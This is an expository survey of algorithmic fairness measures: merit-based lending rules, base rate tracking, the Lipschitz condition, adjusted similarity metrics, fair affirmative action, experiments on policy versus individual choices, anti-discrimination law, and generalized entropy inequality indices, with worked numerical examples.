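Joseph and colleagues state that their rule does not require statistical parity, because a less creditworthy population may get fewer loans. The gap in loans can also be much larger than the difference in qualification. Suppose one member of S and one member of T compete for a single loan every day. The member of S always has an 80% chance of repaying, and the member of T an 81% chance. The bank may choose the member of T every time, so T gets all the loans even though its members are only one percentage point more likely to repay.

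Even equally qualified groups can get very different shares of the loans. Suppose the better applicant comes from S on half the days and from T on the other half. The bank lends to the member of T whenever she is better, but flips a coin to choose between the two applicants whenever the member of S is better. It never gives the less qualified applicant the better chance, yet T gets 75% of the loans. The merit rule allows this because it compares only people who apply on the same day.

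In *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues base the rule on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever they start in society. The formal rule is weaker than this principle because it permits the coin-flipping bank, where a talented member of S has worse prospects than an equally talented member of T.

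The merit rule is stricter in another respect than equal opportunity, which Joseph and colleagues describe as a constraint on averages. A bank that approves half of the qualified applicants in each group, choosing them by surname, satisfies equal opportunity but breaks the merit rule.

A bank also has to learn who is qualified, and Joseph and colleagues require it to be fair while it learns. Their method starts by choosing at random and favors an applicant only once the data show with high confidence that she is better. If one applicant from each group competes each day, the groups start with equal chances, which may become unequal as the bank learns. This caution slows learning. If the bank knows only which group each applicant belongs to, the time a fair method needs to do reasonably well grows with the cube of the number of groups, whereas without the fairness requirement it grows only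 in proportion to that number.

The definition of merit can determine the result for groups. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, consider choices between people whose skills are hard to compare, such as academics from different fields. They define a person's quality as her rank within her own group. Every group then has the same distribution of quality, so choosing everyone above a given true rank produces statistical parity. A rule that accepts the top 45% of T and the top 45% of S would refuse 15 people in T who would repay and accept 15 in S who would not. Parity would hold, but the true positive rates would be 75% in T and 100% in S. Under this definition, fairness to individuals guarantees statistical parity but not equalized odds.

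### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that a group measure can do what the Lipschitz condition was meant to do. *Base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. With h̄ for a group's average score and μ for its base rate,

h̄(T) − h̄(S) = μ(T) − μ(S).

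The bank with perfect foresight satisfies this, since both differences are 0.3. The constant score does not, because the average scores are equal.

Eva splits the requirement in two. One half, which he calls BRT1, forbids the scores to differ by more than the base rates, and the other half forbids them to differ by less. BRT1 has the same form as the Lipschitz condition:

- For individuals: D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y)
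- For groups: |h̄(S) − h̄(T)| ≤ |μ(S) − μ(T)|

In both cases, a difference in treatment must not exceed a relevant difference between those treated. The group version compares groups instead of individuals, and it measures their differences by base rates instead of the similarity metric.

Despite this likeness, the Lipschitz condition does not imply BRT1. Räz's contraction left two groups 9 points apart, although both started with the same average score. If the original scores were the true chances of repaying, the base rates were equal and BRT1 allows no gap. The implication does hold in the special case where distance means the difference in true chances and the bank must make scores differ by exactly that distance. The bank can then only shift the true chances by a constant or reverse their order, and either way the average scores differ by the same amount as the base rates.

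Eva prefers the group version mainly because nobody has a principled way to choose the similarity metric. If a second algorithm finds the relevant features, someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and using the Lipschitz condition again would lead to a regress. Several equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics. Human judges may be biased, as Fleisher pointed out. Eva argues that groups avoid these problems because the share of members with a trait is a natural measure of how alike two groups are in that trait.

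But base rate tracking also requires choices. Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and the two comparisons can give conflicting results. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 and average scores of 5/6 and 1/2. Both differences are 1/3, but the first group's base rate is twice the second's while its average score is only 1.67 times as high. Another choice is what to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so a score that tracks arrests may not track crime.

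### Whether group measures can replace individual fairness

Eva tests both standards on six kinds of mistreatment that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Four of them, including open discrimination and *redlining* (denying services to people in minority neighborhoods), lower the scores of a whole group. BRT1 detects this if the groups have similar base rates. Eva concedes that the other two, the self-fulfilling prophecy and *reverse tokenism*, are harder to detect. In reverse tokenism, a firm rejects a well-qualified outsider so that members of S cannot complain of bias. Both practices can involve swapping the scores of a strong and a weak candidate from the same group, which leaves the group's average unchanged.

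Eva replies that other group measures will often detect such swaps. Suppose the bank with perfect foresight swaps the scores of ten qualified members of S with those of ten unqualified members of S. Base rate tracking still holds, but the true positive rate in S falls from 100% to 67% while the rate in T stays at 100%.

In such combinations, however, the other measures do all the work. Suppose that equalized odds hold, so that people who would repay have the same average score t in both groups, and people who would default have the same average score f. A group's average score is then f + μ(t − f), and the difference between the groups is

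h̄(T) − h̄(S) = (t − f) · [μ(T) − μ(S)].

Since t − f is never larger than 1, the scores cannot differ by more than the base rates, so equalized odds already imply BRT1. Stewart, Eva and colleagues prove that full base rate tracking and equalized odds can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They also prove that calibration implies base rate tracking. Adding BRT1 to equalized odds, or base rate tracking to calibration, is therefore redundant.

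Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, suggest pairing equalized odds with a different condition, *spanning*, which requires each group's base rate to lie between its lowest and highest scores. Suppose everyone who will reoffend has a score of 2/3 and everyone else has 1/3. If two groups have base rates of 1/3 and 2/3, spanning and equalized odds both hold, but base rate tracking fails. Spanning is a weak test, and Nielsen and Stewart do not claim it is sufficient for fairness.

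A bank can satisfy all these measures and still mistreat individuals. Suppose that two groups of 100 each have 50 qualified members, and that the bank could identify them perfectly. Instead, in each group it gives a score of 0.8 to 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, and a score of 0.2 to everyone else. The scores are calibrated, the averages are equal and equalized odds hold. Yet ten qualified people in each group have a score of 0.2 while others just as qualified have 0.8. A Lipschitz condition based on qualification forbids this. Eva could answer that neither group suffers as a group, but that doesn't address whether group measures can protect individuals.

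Base rate tracking can also fail to detect redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from neighborhoods alone and ignores income and credit history. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of applicants in the north of a city and 40% in the south would repay, whatever their race. The bank scores them 0.8 and 0.4 and lends only in the north. The south is home to 80 of 100 minority applicants and 20 of 100 majority applicants. The average scores are therefore 0.48 for minority applicants and 0.72 for majority applicants, which equal the base rates, so base rate tracking holds. But the bank lends to only 33% of the minority applicants who would repay, compared with 89% of the majority applicants who would. A similarity metric based on income and credit history would reveal the problem, because it would place applicants with the same finances close together wherever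 they live.

Equalized odds also fails here, but it fails in Hedden's coin example too, where nobody is mistreated. Hardt and colleagues show that this difficulty extends to every *oblivious* measure, meaning one that uses only the true outcomes, the predictions and group membership. They prove that situations people might judge very differently can produce identical statistics on these three variables, so no oblivious measure can tell them apart. An auditor has to look at the features behind the scores, as the Lipschitz condition requires.

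Enforcing a group measure can even create unfairness between individuals. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, study a requirement that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Suppose T has 1,000 applicants, each with a 60% chance of repaying, and S has 100, of whom 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. The bank gains one unit from each loan repaid and loses one from each default, so it would lend to everyone without the requirement. But if it lends to anyone in T, 60% of its borrowers there will repay, and it can match this in S only by refusing the 50 best applicants. Lending to T and to the weaker half of S earns 210 units on average, while lending only to S earns 50, so the bank makes more by rejecting the most qualified people in S.

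Group measures can protect individuals fully if they apply to every possible grouping of the population. Stewart shows that equalized odds hold for every grouping exactly when all people with the same true outcome have the same score, which is the standard of individual fairness that the bank with perfect foresight met. The reason is that a grouping can put each person in a group of one, whose average score is that person's own. Base rate tracking for every grouping is stricter. A single person's base rate is either 0 or 1, so if the population includes both kinds of people, only perfect predictions satisfy the measure. Binns similarly argues that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness, since even an individually fair model generalizes about people who share the same features. Stewart accepts that fairness for every grouping is usually unattainable, so in practice someone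 still has to choose which groups to compare.

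## How policy decides who counts as similar

Someone also has to choose the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. They are skeptical of the companies that make the decisions and want the metric to be public and open to revision. Many institutions already use a metric without calling it one. A bank that ranks applicants by credit score, or a college that combines grades with test results, has decided which applicants count as alike.

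Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can supply many of the metric's distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight. The earthmover distance, which limits the gap an individually fair rule can produce between groups, is an average of these cross-group distances. The size of the permitted gap therefore depends on the comparisons most likely to need human judgment.

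### Free choice or unjust structures

Binns argues that these comparisons should depend on why the groups differ. Suppose a college's applicants from group A have lower test scores and graduation rates than its applicants from group B. The admissions staff might attribute the gap to free choice, for example because members of B spend more time on their applications and study harder once they arrive. In that case, they can compare the scores without adjusting them, which Binns calls using the "raw" metric. Or they might attribute the gap to unjust structures, such as expensive test preparation and obstacles on campus. If they agree that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from A by an average of 100 points, they can count an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from B with 1600.

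Binns matches each explanation with one individual measure and one group measure.

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw metric | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Group-adjusted metric | Statistical parity |

Calibration suits the first explanation because it allows the groups' base rates to differ. Statistical parity suits the second if the staff believe that injustice accounts for the whole difference. Individual fairness conflicts with statistical parity under the raw metric but can conflict with calibration under an adjusted one, so in Binns's view it may align with either group measure.

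An invented example shows how much the adjustment matters. A college has 115 places and 100 applicants from each group. The distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores, divided by 400. The first rule uses raw scores, and the second adds 100 points to every score in group A.

| Group and score | Applicants | Chance with raw scores | Chance with adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
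| A, 1300 | 40 | 25% | 37.5% |
| A, 1400 | 40 | 50% | 62.5% |
| A, 1500 | 20 | 75% | 87.5% |
| B, 1400 | 40 | 50% | 37.5% |
| B, 1500 | 40 | 75% | 62.5% |
| B, 1600 | 20 | 100% | 87.5% |

Both rules fill 115 places on average. The first admits 45% of A and 70% of B, and the second admits 57.5% of each. Each rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition under its own metric and violates it under the other. Under the raw metric, the second rule is unfair to an applicant from B with 1500 points, who is 25 percentage points less likely to be admitted than an applicant from A with the same score. Under the adjusted metric, the first rule is unfair to the applicant from A with 1500 points, who is 25 percentage points less likely to be admitted than an applicant from B with 1600, whom that metric counts as her equal.

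The number of points the college adds determines the largest gap that an individually fair rule can produce. Without an adjustment, the limit is 25 percentage points. Adding 60 points to the scores in A lowers it to 10. Adding 100 gives the two groups identical adjusted scores, which lowers the limit to zero, so individual fairness then guarantees statistical parity.

The adjustment gives the same 100 points to every member of A, including those whose parents paid for tutors. A critic might say that this judges people by their group, while the raw metric judges them as individuals. Binns replies that the raw metric generalizes too, because a model predicts how an applicant with 1500 points will do from how earlier students with similar records did.

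Binns contrasts this with *individualized justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should consider each case on its own facts. This idea also goes back to Aristotle, who thought that general rules could not settle some questions about human behavior. An admissions officer following it would look for circumstances that the application form leaves out, which no fixed metric can do. Binns's reply removes one objection to group adjustments, but it does not show that all generalizations are equally acceptable. One can still hold that a college may generalize from test scores but not from race.

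### What the measurements show

The staff's two explanations resemble two assumptions that the researchers Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the traits a decision-maker cares about from the measurements available. A college might want students with perseverance but have only their answers to a questionnaire, and an employer who wants someone who knows the job might count years of experience.

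One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements show people nearly as they are. If d is the true distance between two people and d̂ the measured distance, then for every pair

|d(x, y) − d̂(x, y)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in their true traits. In symbols, EM(A, B) ≤ ε, where EM is the earthmover distance calculated from the true distances and ε is also small.

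Friedler and colleagues point out that Dwork and colleagues need a version of both assumptions to get from individual fairness to statistical parity. The college can apply the Lipschitz condition only if it knows the true distances, and the condition leads to nearly equal rates only if the groups are close together.

When the data show a large difference between groups, however, the two assumptions cannot both hold. If measurement changes no distance by more than δ, and the groups are truly no more than ε apart, the measured groups are at most ε + δ apart. At the college, the measured groups are 0.25 apart, so if test scores misstate distances by at most 0.05, the groups truly differ by at least 0.2. The groups can be equal only if the scores misstate the distance between some pairs of applicants by at least 0.25.

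Friedler and colleagues conclude that each assumption calls for a different kind of rule. If the scores are accurate and the groups differ, forcing equal rates gives some members of the more able group worse decisions than less able people in the other group. If the groups are equal and the scores understate one of them, a rule that follows the scores discriminates against that group. They call individual fairness discriminatory in this second case, by which they mean individual fairness on the measured scores. A rule that satisfied the Lipschitz condition on the true traits would admit equal groups at equal rates. But nobody can observe the true traits, so an adjusted metric is only an estimate, and Friedler and colleagues argue that no rule can guarantee fairness on those traits when the measurements are biased in this way.

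The assumption that the groups are equal can also be read in two ways. The groups may really be equal, or the decision-maker may think it right to treat them as equal because their differences come from circumstances outside their members' control. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings together because the mathematics is the same, but each depends on different evidence. Binns's example of a bank illustrates both. The bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so a man and a woman who paid equally late may have different records. It also finds that women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency makes the records misleading, and correcting them should improve the bank's predictions. Records that reflect the unpredictable expenses may predict defaults correctly, so a bank that adjusts them is accepting some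 extra losses for the sake of justice.

A college could look for errors of the first kind by checking whether students from A with 1500 points do as well as students from B with 1600. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. But students of equal ability may not get equal results later either, because, as Binns notes, students from A may face more obstacles after admission. Those obstacles would lower their graduation rate even if their scores had understated their ability.

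The right metric also depends on what the college wants to reward. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that looks for achievement at the time of admission, another that looks for innate potential, and a third that wants to admit students from different social classes at about the same rate. The first could accept a difference in scores as real, while the third has to treat the classes as equal whatever their scores. Friedler and colleagues relate this to the economist John Roemer's question of when society should stop equalizing people's opportunities and start holding them responsible for their own efforts. A college that thinks this age comes before the admissions test has less reason to adjust the scores than one that thinks it comes after.

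### Whether the metric assumes its own conclusion

Dwork and colleagues describe a general way to make individual fairness produce statistical parity. The decision-maker looks for a new metric d′ that stays as close as possible to the original metric d but makes the earthmover distance between the two groups small. A natural approach is to change the distances between members of different groups and leave those within each group mostly alone. The strongest members of one group then count as similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their scores differ.

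A critic can call this circular because individual fairness produces group fairness only after group fairness has been built into the measure of similarity, as when the bank corrected its scores until the groups matched. Binns reports a similar complaint about Aristotle's maxim, which some philosophers call "empty" because it does not specify which similarities matter. A man and a woman with the same finances are alike only if we ignore their sex, and the maxim gives no reason to ignore it.

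Supporters of the adjustment can reply that the raw metric was wrong. Dwork and colleagues mention the view that such a metric can miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. If 1500 points in A show the same potential as 1600 in B, a college that prefers the applicant from B treats equally promising applicants differently. The adjustment corrects this mistake for the sake of individuals, and equal admission rates follow. Supporters can add that the raw metric also needs a defense, because using it assumes that a point means the same in both groups, and this assumption permits the gap of 25 percentage points.

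Which side is right depends on how the college chose its adjustment. Suppose research finds that adversity lowers scores by 60 points. A college that wants to correct the scores will add 60 and accept that a fair rule may still leave a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the rates. If it adds 100 anyway, it has decided in advance that the rates should be equal, and the critic is right. By the same test, if the research finds an effect of 150 points, the college should accept a metric that puts A ahead of B. Binns mentions this as a possibility that neither of the two assumptions covers.

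In practice, the evidence may be too weak to measure how much of a difference between groups comes from choice and how much from circumstance. Binns admits that agreeing on this split is hard, both empirically and politically, and suggests that the simplest workable assumption may sometimes be that disadvantage explains the whole difference. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is a judgment about groups, so a metric that relies on it cannot provide independent support for statistical parity.

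Even if the college chose the metric to equalize the groups, the Lipschitz condition prevents it from meeting its target by using surnames to choose among applicants from A with the same score. The circularity affects only the comparison between the groups' averages.

### Fair affirmative action

A decision-maker can also pursue equal rates without changing the metric. Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise, *fair affirmative action*, that relaxes the Lipschitz condition only between groups. They think this is reasonable when members of one group qualify less often under the original metric, or when distances between the groups are less reliable than those within them.

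The method works as follows:

1. Give each member x of the disadvantaged group S a lottery μₓ over the members of the other group T. Taken together, the lotteries must select every member of T equally often. Similar members of S must have similar lotteries, so that D(μₓ, μₓ′) ≤ d(x, x′). Among all the ways to do this, choose the one with the smallest average distance between the members of S and the people their lotteries select.
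2. Choose a rule for T alone that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and is best for the decision-maker. In judging what is best, count the members of S as well, through the people in T to whom the lotteries assign them.
3. For each member of S, draw someone from her lottery and treat her as the rule treats that person.

In the example of the lender with two tiers of borrowers, only 10 of the 100 people in S are in the high tier, compared with 810 of the 900 in T, and people in different tiers are at distance 1. The first step assigns everyone in the high tier of S to someone in the high tier of T. Each of the 90 people in the low tier of S is assigned at random, with an 8/9 chance of getting someone from the high tier of T and a 1/9 chance of getting someone from the low tier. The average distance is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. If the lender still finds it best to show the better loan offer to the high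 tier of T and the worse offer to the low tier, the chances of seeing the better offer are as follows.

| Tier | Members of S | Members of T |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 89% | 0% |
| Whole group | 90% | 90% |

Dwork and colleagues prove that this rule gives the two groups equal rates, or rates that differ by at most a small amount ε if the lotteries select members of T only approximately equally often. The Lipschitz condition holds within each group. Between groups, the largest excess over the permitted difference for each member x of S has a limit on average:

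average over x in S of max [D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y)] ≤ C,

where the maximum is over all y in T and C is the average distance in the first step.

The proof uses the person z whom the lottery selects for x. Since y and z both belong to T, their treatment differs by at most d(z, y). By the triangle inequality, this is at most d(x, y) + d(x, z). The excess for x is therefore at most the distance from x to z, averaged over x's lottery. Averaging this bound over everyone in S gives C.

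In the example, the excess reaches this limit. A low-tier member of S has an 89% chance of the better offer, while a low-tier member of T has no chance of it, although the metric puts them at distance 0. Since 90% of S is in the low tier, the average excess is 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.8. When the groups are far apart, the limit therefore does little to protect the 90 people in the low tier of T.

The lotteries protect the best-qualified members of S. If the lender had simply dropped the Lipschitz condition between the groups and required equal rates, it could have shown the better offer to everyone in the low tier of S and to nobody in the high tier. The rate in S would still be 90%, and the condition would hold within S because the tiers are at distance 1. Dwork and colleagues designed their method partly to prevent such a self-fulfilling prophecy.

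If the lender instead adjusted the metric to make the groups alike, it would have to move 80 of the 90 people in the low tier of S to the high tier, and it would need a reason to choose those 80. Fair affirmative action gives all 90 the same chance. It also leaves the original metric in place, so anyone can see how far the lender has departed from individual fairness. The method does not show that individual fairness guarantees group fairness, because the lender reaches equal rates by violating individual fairness between groups.

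### Judging policies and judging people

People who set a policy may not want to follow it when they decide about individuals. Munguia Gomez and Levine (2022, *The policy-people gap*) found that people tend to choose policies that favor disadvantaged applicants, but when choosing between two individuals, they tend to pick the more advantaged applicant with better scores. Munguia Gomez's 2023 dissertation, *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, describes the experiments in detail.

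In the first experiment, 190 participants at a national conference on college admissions read about two applicants with the same grades, number of activities and strength of recommendations. One had an SAT score of 1350 and a household income of $120,000, and the other had a score of 1200 and an income of $60,000. Some participants first chose which applicant to admit. Others first chose between two policies, each of which would typically admit applicants like one of the two. Everyone then answered the other question, with the same information in front of them.

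Of the participants who first chose between individuals, 70% preferred the applicant with the higher score. Only 37% of those who first chose between policies preferred the policy that favored such applicants. The difference also appeared within people's own answers, since 40% of participants favored different applicants in the two questions.

The later experiments used online participants. In one, people who mostly worked in technical fields were asked to choose between a man who scored 8.1 out of 10 on a programming task and a woman who scored 8.0. Another used the two college applicants again, but participants were told that the policy would apply only to this pair, so choosing a policy had the same effect as choosing a person.

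| Experiment | Participants | Chose the higher scorer as an individual | Chose the policy favoring the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions conference | 190 | 70% | 37% |
| Job interviews | 360 | 64% | 53% |
| Policy for one pair only | 802 | 57% | 46% |
| Both views of fairness explained | 716 | 55% | 29% |
| Told to put fairness to society first | 630 | 41% | 27% |

Across 16 comparisons with 8,653 participants, the odds of favoring the disadvantaged applicant were about 2.5 times as high when people chose a policy. Munguia Gomez and Levine attribute this to two standards of fairness. *Microjustice* concerns whether each person gets what they deserve based on their qualities, and *macrojustice* concerns whether the overall distribution is fair. An experiment tested this explanation (last two rows of the table). Telling participants that their university prioritized macrojustice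 reduced the gap between the two kinds of choice by almost half. It did not significantly change which choice they considered fair, so some may have been following instructions they did not agree with.

The applicants were imaginary and described only briefly, while real admissions officers know much more about the people they choose. This limitation does not easily explain the result of the experiment with a single pair, because the consequences were identical and only the description of the choice differed.

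The results are a problem for proposals to learn the similarity metric from human judges. Binns describes one in which a panel compares pairs of candidates. If the panel behaves like the participants in these experiments, its answers will probably produce something close to the raw metric, even if the same people would vote for a policy that adjusts for disadvantage. If a college adopts an adjusted metric, its staff may also depart from it in particular cases. Those decisions could be unfair to individuals by the college's own metric.

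For a metric, adding 100 points to the scores in A has the same effect on comparisons between the groups as subtracting 100 from the scores in B, but evaluators in the dissertation adjusted more for disadvantage than for advantage. When 35 admissions officers imagined learning about an average applicant's background, they expected to change their impression by 4.1 on a seven-point scale if the applicant was disadvantaged and by 2.9 if the applicant was advantaged. In a simulation, this asymmetry led to a less representative class than equal adjustments in both directions. An institution that leaves the adjustment to individual evaluators may therefore correct for less disadvantage than it intends.

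### What the law permits

American employers cannot freely use the kind of adjusted metric Binns describes. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has forbidden them to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. For example, an employer may not count an applicant's score of 1500 as 1600 because of the applicant's race. The ban does not mention income, so it does not cover an adjustment for poverty.

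Colleges had more freedom to consider race until 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, but only as evidence of her own character or abilities. This approach is closer to individualized justice than to a metric that adds the same number of points to the score of everyone in a group.

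In 2026 the federal government moved further against group adjustments. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, withdrew decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans because it considered the guidance out of step with the law, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the commission's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional, partly because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. By October the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

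The Justice Department's opinion comes close to making the raw metric the legal default. It treats aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively related to the job, so an employer would not have to show that a point means the same in every group. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that the employer's own practice caused the disparity, so they would have no claim over a gap that comes from unequal schooling, even if the schooling was unjust. The opinion states the executive branch's view and does not bind the courts.

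European Union law gives employers more freedom to prefer candidates by sex, but mainly when the candidates are equally qualified. In Kalanke (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider whether reasons specific to a male candidate might favor him. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule under which a sufficiently qualified woman could be preferred to a better qualified man.

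On the raw metric, two equally qualified candidates are at distance 0, so even using sex to break a tie violates the Lipschitz condition. European law allows such tie-breaks but does not let an employer add enough points to override a clear difference in qualification. It is stricter about insurance, and since December 2012 has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums under new contracts, even when sex helps to predict risk.

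A 2022 directive on company boards combines a group target with a rule for choosing between individuals. It set large listed companies a target of filling at least 40% of non-executive director posts, or 33% of all director posts, with members of the underrepresented sex by June 30, 2026. Companies that fall short must generally prefer a candidate of that sex when two candidates are equally qualified. Such ties may be rare, so a company can always follow this rule and still miss the target.

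## Inequality indices that measure both kinds of unfairness

The disputes over adjusted scores all concern the similarity metric. Speicher and colleagues propose a measure, equality of benefit, that does not use such a metric. Under this measure, perfect fairness to individuals guarantees a kind of fairness to groups, for any choice of groups.

### The index

A person's benefit, as before, is the decision minus the true outcome, plus 1, which makes it 2 for an undeserved loan, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrongful refusal. The *generalized entropy index* of these benefits is

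I(b) = 1 / [nα(α − 1)] · Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

where n is the number of people, bᵢ is person i's benefit and μ is the average benefit. Dividing by μ means that only relative differences count, so doubling everyone's benefit changes nothing. The exponent α sets how much weight very high benefits get. It can be any number except 0 and 1, which need separate formulas with logarithms. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, and the index is then the variance of the benefits divided by 2μ².

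The 24 bank applicants have an average benefit of 1. In the sum, the three with a benefit of 2 add 3 each, the three with 0 subtract 1 each, and the eighteen with 1 add nothing. Dividing the total of 6 by 2 × 24 gives an index of 0.125.

The index depends on how one scales the benefits. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, run some of their tests with benefits of 13, 8 and 3 instead of 2, 1 and 0. On that scale the same 24 decisions have an index of 0.049. Jin and colleagues warn that adding too large a constant can make unfairness hard to detect. A value such as 0.125 therefore means little by itself, but one can use the index to rank different rules for the same applicants.

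### How the total splits into two parts

Suppose person i belongs to group g, whose average benefit is μ_g. Her term in the sum can be rewritten as

(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1 = (μ_g/μ)^α · [(bᵢ/μ_g)^α − 1] + [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1].

The first part compares her with her group, and the second compares her group with the whole population. Adding up everyone's terms and dividing by nα(α − 1) gives

I(b) = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α · I(b^g) + 1/[α(α − 1)] · Σ_g (n_g/n)[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1],

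where n_g is the size of group g and I(b^g) is the index for its members alone. The first sum is the *within-group* part. The second is the *between-group* part, which equals the index of an imaginary population in which everyone receives their group's average. Many other measures of inequality, including the well-known Gini index, cannot be split up this way.

Neither part can be negative. The function (x^α − 1)/[α(α − 1)] is convex (its curve bends upward), so its average over several numbers is at least its value at their average. The ratios bᵢ/μ average 1, where the function is 0, so the index is at least 0 for any population, including each group and the imaginary population.

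If the total is zero, both parts must be zero for every possible grouping, so individual fairness in this sense does guarantee group fairness. We hardly need the formula to show this, because if everyone has the same benefit, all groups have the same average.

The converse fails, because the between-group part can be 0 when the whole index is not. Suppose there are two groups of two people. In each group, the bank lends to one person who will default, whose benefit is 2, and refuses one who would have repaid, whose benefit is 0. The average benefit is 1, both overall and within each group. The index is therefore (3 − 1 + 3 − 1)/8 = 0.5, but the between-group part is 0.

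The zero also depends on the grouping. If the two people at 2 are over 40 and the two at 0 are younger, the between-group part for age is 0.5, which is the total. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further, for example by sex and age instead of sex alone, never lowers the between-group part. If each person is a separate group, the between-group part equals the total.

The implication also fails if "individual unfairness" means only the within-group part of the index, as it does in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026). Suppose two men and two women would all default, and the bank lends to both men and neither woman. Each man has a benefit of 2 and each woman has a benefit of 1. The within-group part is zero, and the between-group part makes up the whole index of 0.056.

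### What equal benefit guarantees

A group's average benefit is its approval rate minus its base rate, plus 1. The difference in approval rates between two groups is therefore the difference in their base rates plus the difference in their average benefits. For the 24 applicants, about 17 points of the 33-percentage-point gap come from the base rates and about 17 from the benefits. If the average benefits were equal, the 17 points from the base rates would remain.

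Equal average benefit is thus base rate tracking, the measure Eva favors, applied to decisions instead of scores. It implies statistical parity only if the base rates are equal. Jin and colleagues show that equalized odds also makes the between-group part zero if base rates are equal, but not in general. Suppose 60 of 100 people in T and 30 of 100 in S would repay, and a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the rest in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the average benefit is 0.96 in T and 1.08 in S.

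Zero total inequality is also a very demanding condition. Everyone must have the same benefit, which happens only if every decision is correct or if the bank lends to everyone and everyone defaults. In practice, the guarantee covers only a bank that predicts every outcome correctly, and such a bank leaves the base-rate gap in place.

One could change the definition of benefit to match another group measure, as Speicher and colleagues do for several measures. The table applies three definitions to the 24 applicants.

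| Benefit | Total | Between men and women | Total is zero if the bank | Between-group part is zero under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision minus outcome plus 1 | 0.125 | 0.003 | decides every case correctly | base rate tracking |
| 1 for approval, 0 for refusal | 0.500 | 0.056 | approves everyone | statistical parity |
| The same, counting only people who would repay | 0.167 | 0.014 | approves everyone who would repay | equal opportunity |

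The implication holds in every row, because if everyone receives the same benefit, every group has the same average benefit. But the bank can get statistical parity from it only by treating everyone identically, which already produced equal rates under the Lipschitz condition.

### Reducing inequality without eliminating it

Real rules have some inequality, so it matters whether reducing the total also brings the groups closer together. The total does limit the between-group part, since neither part is negative. For two groups of equal size and α = 2, the between-group part is Δ²/(8μ²), where Δ is the difference in average benefit. Therefore

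Δ ≤ μ · √(8I).

For the bank, this gives a limit of 1, while the actual difference is 0.17, so the limit is too loose to be useful here. By contrast, the lottery by score reached the earthmover bound exactly.

Below the limit, the two can move in opposite directions. For example, Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers on ten people in three groups, with base rates of 50%, 25% and 75%.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
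|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 6 |
| Approval rates | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 25%, 75% |
| Total index | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Between-group part | 0.025 | 0 |
| Within-group part | 0.175 | 0.300 |

Replacing the second classifier with the first lowers total inequality but raises the between-group part from zero. It also produces statistical parity, so the change improves one group measure and worsens the other.

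Jin and colleagues used two real data sets to test the effect of limiting the total index. With Adult, a census data set, they predicted who earns at least $50,000 a year and compared men with women. With COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, they predicted who will be arrested again within two years and compared white with African-American defendants. Their method chose among cutoffs on a logistic regression score to minimize errors while keeping the index below a set limit. As they tightened the limit, the between-group part rose in one data set and fell in the other. The gap in false negative rates widened on Adult and narrowed on COMPAS. They conclude that controlling the total has no specific effect on equalized odds.

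Even a useless rule can have a low total index. Suppose a bank cannot tell its applicants apart and only 10% would repay. Refusing everyone is right 90% of the time and has an index of 0.056, while approving everyone is right only 10% of the time but has a lower index of 0.012. Speicher and colleagues show that whenever fewer than half of applicants would repay, approving everyone gives such a bank its lowest possible index.

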